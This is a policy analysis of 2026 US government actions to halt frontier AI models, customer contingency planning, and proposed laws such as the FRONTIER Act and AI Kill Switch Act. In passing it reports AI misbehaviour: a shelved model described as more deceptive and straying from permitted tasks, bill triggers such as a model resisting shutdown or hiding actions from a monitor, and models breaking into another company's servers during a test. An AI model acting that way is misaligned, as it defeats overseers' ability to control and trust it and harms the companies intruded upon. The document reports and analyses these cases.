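Customers also have to plan for an order, and their plans affect how much an order costs the developer. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every place where their software uses a frontier model, directly or through another supplier's product. This is difficult because a program may be set to use "the latest model" rather than a named one, so it switches to a new model on launch day without anyone deciding to switch.

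Suppose an insurer uses Fable 5 to summarise claims. Following the firm's advice, it might:

1. list which tools send requests to Fable 5, and which employees and contractors abroad use them
2. set the software to switch to Opus 4.8 if Fable 5 stops responding
3. test beforehand whether Opus 4.8 summarises claims well enough, and whether its customers and regulators allow the switch
4. keep a record of when access ended and which model replaced it.

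The third step takes the most work, because a different model may make different mistakes and a contract may restrict which companies can process the data. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have kept the insurer working in June, but if a dispute took all of Anthropic's models offline, the insurer would need a model from another company.

Switching from one US developer to another reduces the risk only partly, because the same government can issue orders to both. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers would protect the insurer better, but the insurer would have to run the model itself and probably accept weaker performance.

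HSF Kramer likewise tells businesses to review their contingency plans and supplier contracts. A customer might reasonably ask for a refund during a shutdown, a right to end the contract or a guaranteed substitute. These terms would move part of the cost of an order from customers to the developer, which would make the developer more willing to wait for a review. Neither firm reports how many clients have changed their contracts, so it's unclear whether they have followed the advice.

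There is little firm evidence that customers moved away because of the June order. The largest known move was by the Pentagon, which announced that month that it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). That move followed from the Pentagon's own dispute with the company. Foreign governments had a stronger reason to look elsewhere, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the order had undercut the administration's programme for exporting American AI. But Axios also noted that those governments know they can't rely on home-grown AI alone and ignore the leading models.

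### Delays that companies chose themselves

Some of the longest known delays since the summer have had explanations that don't involve the government. On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

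No official is known to have asked OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 back. The reported faults also differ from officials' concerns in June, which were about what criminals might get Fable 5 to do. OpenAI's tests found problems in how GPT-6.1 behaved for ordinary users. Officials may have seen the model during a review and raised the same concerns, but no public evidence suggests this.

Two Anthropic decisions became public on November 30, and press reports sometimes merge them. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks,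 according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

The training delay is hard to explain as a way of avoiding an order. The US framework reportedly covers models close to launch, and the June letter dealt with models already on sale. Neither gives a developer much reason to postpone work on a model that does not exist yet. Amodei had also argued for slower progress on safety grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Johnson reports that Amodei also hoped to push other companies to call for a wider halt.

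The motive for the pause on releases is less clear. A bypassed classifier led to the June order, so Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix its classifiers. Amodei gave only the safety reason, and an outsider can't tell how much the commercial one mattered.

Anthropic's legal structure and voting control make its explanation more believable. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors can't easily force it to launch sooner. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself and that it believed it would lose to rivals if it failed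 to use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic announced the training delay about a month later, which suggests that he was at least partly wrong. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who wants a full pause, called Amodei's steps insufficient in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

### Whether uncertainty slows releases

At the end of June, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government's actions had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS. He had a point at the time, because Fable 5 was offline and only about 20 organisations had access to GPT-5.6. Both models were on general sale less than two weeks later.

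| Date in 2026 | Launch | Known delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 18 full days offline under the June order |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 to the public | 13-day preview at the government's request |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 announced | None known |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security experts only, which Google presented as its own precaution |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | None known |
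| November | Fable 5.2 | None known |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Followed GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved after its own tests |

The three leading US developers all kept launching major models in the five months after the June order. The list leaves out smaller releases and those from Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers.

The table can't show how many models would have come out, or how much sooner, if developers had known the rules. If a company quietly moved a launch from August to September to give officials more time, the delay wouldn't appear in the table. Anthropic's dates help only a little. It launched Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, then took 12 weeks to reach Fable 5.1 and about ten more to reach Fable 5.2. The gaps grew slightly after the order, but a difference of a few weeks could have many causes, including the difficulty of the work. AI also improved quickly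 during this period, which might have hidden a slowdown by giving companies more to release.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Khan's. Government intervention delayed two important launches by a few weeks in June and July. Uncertainty may have caused smaller delays since then, but the public record doesn't show them, and the best-documented later delays happened because companies were dissatisfied with their own models or safeguards. The framework's secrecy makes this hard to settle, because developers don't have to disclose that they are waiting for officials.

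### Whether it favours large firms

The worked example can show how uncertainty might favour large developers. Suppose a small developer's model earns $100,000 a day, a hundredth of the original figure, and its lost customers are also worth a hundredth as much. A review would cost it $3 million and an order $6.8 million, so the review would still have to cut the risk of an order by 44 percentage points to be worthwhile. If lawyers, secure storage and engineers to answer officials' questions added $5 million to the cost of each company's review, the large developer's threshold would rise by less than one point. The small developer's review would cost $8 million, more than an order, so no cut in risk could justify it.

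The amount of money and staff time needed to deal with officials is unknown, but part of it is the same for small companies as for large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic could both spare technical experts for talks in Washington in June. Anthropic could also survive a long dispute, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1. A start-up with one product and enough cash for a year might not survive the shutdown that FutureSearch considered possible.

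But most small developers don't face the choice in the example. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, and the US interventions so far have affected Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest companies in the field. A developer whose models stay below the threshold avoids the delay, and may gain customers who want a second supplier in case their first goes offline. Open-weight developers could benefit in the same way.

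The claim is most convincing for a new company trying to build a closed model as capable as Claude or GPT. It would reach the threshold with no record of working with officials, perhaps no older model for its customers to fall back on, and much less money to sustain it while it waits. No such company is known to have given up or delayed a launch for these reasons, though investors could have refused to fund one before it had a model to review.

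## Proposals for a lawful way to stop a model

No US statute sets out when the government may stop a model. By December 2026, members of Congress, companies and think tanks had proposed several approaches, which differ on what would justify an order, who would decide, how long a restriction could last and how a developer could challenge it.

### The bills in the House

On June 4, eight days before the Fable 5 order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It also proposed that the government license a new kind of private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to check developers' safety practices.

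On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter successor, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It kept the auditors and included an emergency power to stop a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls that power unique. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier.

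| Point | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an order | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, in consultation with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
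| On what evidence | A preliminary determination for a provisional order, and a written finding with facts and reasons for a final one | A determination that the incident occurred |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| How the developer can contest it | A hearing inside Commerce, then the federal district court in Washington once the order is final | A petition to the department within 48 hours, and the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
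| What becomes public | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions | Nothing has to, though Congress gets a report |
| Open-weight models | Covered, including altered copies | Mostly not covered, since the bill applies to companies that offer hosted access |

### June 12 under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been law when Amazon's warning reached officials, Howard Lutnick would first have had to fit the case within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The clause most likely to apply covers models that help someone develop or release a weapon, including a "cyber weapon", with assistance "that is not publicly available". The bill does not define a cyber weapon.

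The wording does exclude information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that other AI models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests would therefore have been much weaker. Anthropic would have done better to stress that some of the flaws were already public, and that nothing in Amazon's report came close to $1 billion in damage.

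Lutnick could still have issued a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. But he would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would remove the danger. Congress would have received a copy by June 15. In reality, four members of the House were still asking for the basic facts on June 18.

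The order could also have been narrower under the bill, which lets the Secretary limit a suspension to certain people or uses, or to the period when a named safeguard is missing. Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 until Anthropic had a better classifier and left Mythos 5 with the security teams that were using it, without anyone needing to check customers' nationalities.

#### The wait for a judge

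The bill gives developers much less help in court. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing on June 13, and Commerce would have had until July 13 to rule. Commerce would have had to hand over the information it relied on and show that its evidence was adequate. But the Secretary who signed the order would also have chosen the hearing officer.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A claim that officials were retaliating against Anthropic, like the one it won in California, might have had to wait. The provisional order could have lasted until July 20 if Anthropic had applied on June 13, and until July 27 at the latest. Fable 5 returned on July 1, so the shutdown could have ended before any judge was allowed to examine the evidence.

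Some delay may be reasonable, because a judge who suspended an order on the second day of a real emergency might let an attack happen. But 45 days is a long time for a product that may have a successor in 12 weeks, and a developer might agree to almost any change to get it back sooner. An early hearing before a judge, with the order still in force, would protect the developer without raising the risk of an attack.

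#### The clause against other routes

The most important protection is a clause making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any attempt to get around it. The clause would not necessarily prevent another letter like Lutnick's of June 12, because it depends on the government's reason for acting. That letter was about military intelligence users abroad. A future Secretary could give the same reason, and the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

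The clause would also do little about the quiet request that delayed GPT-5.6. It covers actions that have the effect of "conditioning" a release, which might include a request. But its remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which would not have helped here because OpenAI chose to accept the request without being forced to.

#### Who would advise the Secretary

The Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult this official, but could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the system. The bill's text supports this criticism, since it creates the post in a single line among the definitions.

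The rules on evidence have a related weakness. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary would have to carry out a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary had published. If the Secretary had published none, the Secretary would not need an assessment. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason to publish nothing, which is close to how the current review framework works.

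#### Open weights

An order would bind the developer and its affiliates, along with anyone who knew of the order and was acting with them. It would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently of the developer. For an open-weight model, the power is therefore useful mainly before publication or for stopping the developer from publishing more.

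### The Kill Switch Act's narrow trigger

Lieu cited the White House's clampdowns on Anthropic and OpenAI as one reason for his bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). He wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The bill would have changed almost nothing on June 12, because although Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, the model had not resisted its developer or harmed anyone. The researchers were also testing the model, and the bill excludes structured testing.

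Homeland Security would therefore have had no grounds for an order. But no clause in the bill bars the government from using other powers, so Commerce could still have sent its letter.

The bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the test ended when the models got into another company's servers, but the bill's wording does not settle this.

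A second problem is the revenue test, which covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test excludes a model in its first year on sale, as Fable 5 was in June. The department could change the definitions by rule.

Other parts of the bill would be useful. Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a single account, user or pattern of use as well as the entire system. This would not have helped Anthropic identify foreign users, but officials could ask for something less drastic than a complete shutdown. A developer could also challenge an order in a federal appeals court immediately, although the order would stay in force during the case and would have no expiry date.

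The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that want safety rules for powerful AI, back the bill. Its name may be a problem abroad, because the day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

### Testing before launch

Neither bill requires anyone outside the company to approve a launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

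Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that this leaves out the main decision. Under both the FRONTIER Act and the earlier draft, nobody has to consider before launch whether to block the model. Sexton, who works for the centre-left think tank Third Way, wants a law that bars a model from sale if it fails its review. OpenAI proposes compulsory government testing but would leave the release decision with the developer. The Center for American Progress is more concerned with limiting the president's power to stop a model.

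| Point | OpenAI | Third Way | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The planned release of one of the most capable models | The planned release of a frontier model | A model that threatens national security |
| Who decides | CAISI tests the model, and the developer decides | CAISI or a licensed auditor | The executive branch |
| On what evidence | Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards | A full safety review, with classified information | Not specified |
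| How long a restriction lasts | CAISI cannot impose one | For a set time, and reversible where possible | Temporarily |
| How the developer can contest it | No order to contest | Not specified | In court, and perhaps through an override by Congress |
| What becomes public | The findings and the developer's response | As much of the evaluation as practicable | Mandatory disclosures |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered |

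#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, the day President Trump signed the executive order. Under its proposal, CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a launch. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had the staff and equipment to do it.

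The deadline would give CAISI a reason to work quickly and would protect developers from an endless review. But it would also let a model through untested if the government underfunded the agency. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test it cannot fail. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. Companies that already work with CAISI would meet that requirement more easily than newcomers. However, OpenAI would have to publish unfavourable findings and explain its response, which the current framework does not require.

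#### Amodei and Hassabis

Dario Amodei has called for a government power to block a deployment, with protection against favouritism. This goes further than his position in 2025, when he urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic would benefit from the protection against favouritism more than most, because it is the only US developer that officials have taken offline. It would also benefit if its rivals had to meet the standards it has voluntarily promised to meet. Still, officials could use the proposed power against Amodei's own company.

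Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. It could draw on engineers who know the models well and might update its tests faster than an agency. But companies would be helping to set rules for themselves and their competitors, and Google sells frontier models. The body also could not make an unwilling developer withdraw a model unless a law made its decisions binding. It would therefore work better as a source of tests for CAISI or a court than as a replacement for either.

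#### Whether earlier testing would have prevented the June order

Compulsory testing would probably not have kept Fable 5 off the market. Officials and outsiders had already tested the model, and Anthropic still launched it. A formal reviewer with the same evidence might well have cleared it, and Amazon would then have found the same bypass a few days later.

OpenAI's plan would have produced a public record of what CAISI had tested and concluded, which would have settled much of the argument over whether the government had approved the launch. But the plan includes no way to stop a model after launch, so officials who were still worried would have turned to export law. Third Way's proposal could have handled the new finding better because Sexton wants reviews to continue after release, but he does not explain who could reopen a decision or how quickly.

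The Center for American Progress plan would have applied most directly to Lutnick's letter, because it would require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever law it uses. Lutnick could not have avoided those checks by calling the problem a diversion risk, as he might under the FRONTIER Act. The group accepts that an administration may sometimes have to act, and that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. The group has a political interest in limiting President Trump, but its rule would bind a Democratic president too. The plan is only an outline, but it lacks a threshold for action and time limits.

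### The case against approval before release

The R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, think that requiring approval before release is a mistake in itself. They argue that better criteria and faster appeals would only make a bad system run more smoothly. Both generally favour limited government, so their opposition is unsurprising, but some strong evidence supports their argument.

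Approval systems tend to be slow because officials are blamed for harmful products they allow, while few people notice useful ones they delay. Even Sexton concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years or decades. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a review nearly that slow would amount to a ban.

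An administration could also use its approval power to delay a company it disliked or to seek changes unrelated to safety, and a developer waiting to launch would have good reason to agree. Foreign developers of open-weight models could still release them without permission. Because a hosted model can be switched off, the government could instead wait for evidence of harm before acting, or leave the matter to ordinary law and lawsuits.

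In defense of vetting, Sexton argues that the White House already has an effective veto, so the choice is between a lawful veto and an improvised one. This is a good answer to companies that hope to be left alone, but it is weak against R Street, which also opposes the informal system. OpenAI's deadline better addresses concerns about delay, because an agency that missed it would lose its chance to influence the launch.

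The hardest objection to answer, for those who would rely on lawsuits or wait for evidence, is that some harm cannot be undone. Suing a developer after an attack on a power grid would not help the people who had died in it, and the damage might be more than the company could pay. Waiting for evidence works only if the first sign of trouble comes before an attack, as when a researcher reports a way around a model's safeguards.

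The case for requiring government approval of every frontier model before release depends partly on where the model runs. For a hosted model, testing before launch and an emergency power to stop it quickly afterwards would give much of the same protection with less delay. The case for approval is stronger for open-weight models, because no one can stop them once the weights are published. But a US law would be least effective for these models, since some of their leading developers are in China.

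### Prospects in the next Congress

Neither bill had left committee by early December. The Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act was before Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on keeping models contained. That month, Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

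Rep. Ted Lieu wants his AI kill switch bill passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027, when pending bills expire and their sponsors have to introduce them again. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argued in August that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without permission. There is little time left, but his position will improve in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party takes control of both chambers. House Democrats elected him to the post, their fourth-highest, on November 18.

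The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is its effect on state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single national rule would give developers a commercial reason to support the bill even with its emergency power. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes earlier objections to the June draft over the same issue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

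Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Trahan has moved closer to his position. On November 19 she published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standards, though Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed. Obernolte may find the new version harder to support, and he will be in the minority. But he and Lieu led the previous Congress's bipartisan task force on AI, so a compromise is possible.

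Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, says the party's planned bills would require independent testing of advanced systems. Independent testing seems to have wider support among Democrats than any particular power to stop a model.

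Any bill will also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act's clause against using other routes to stop a model is especially hard to pass, because it would take away some of the freedom his administration used in June. He could more easily accept a version that kept the emergency power and dropped the clause, but developers could then receive orders under the new law as well as the kind of letters the government sent before it.

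Congress can investigate without the president's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in 2027. It advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Developers that made private promises to officials to get a model released may soon have to explain them in public.
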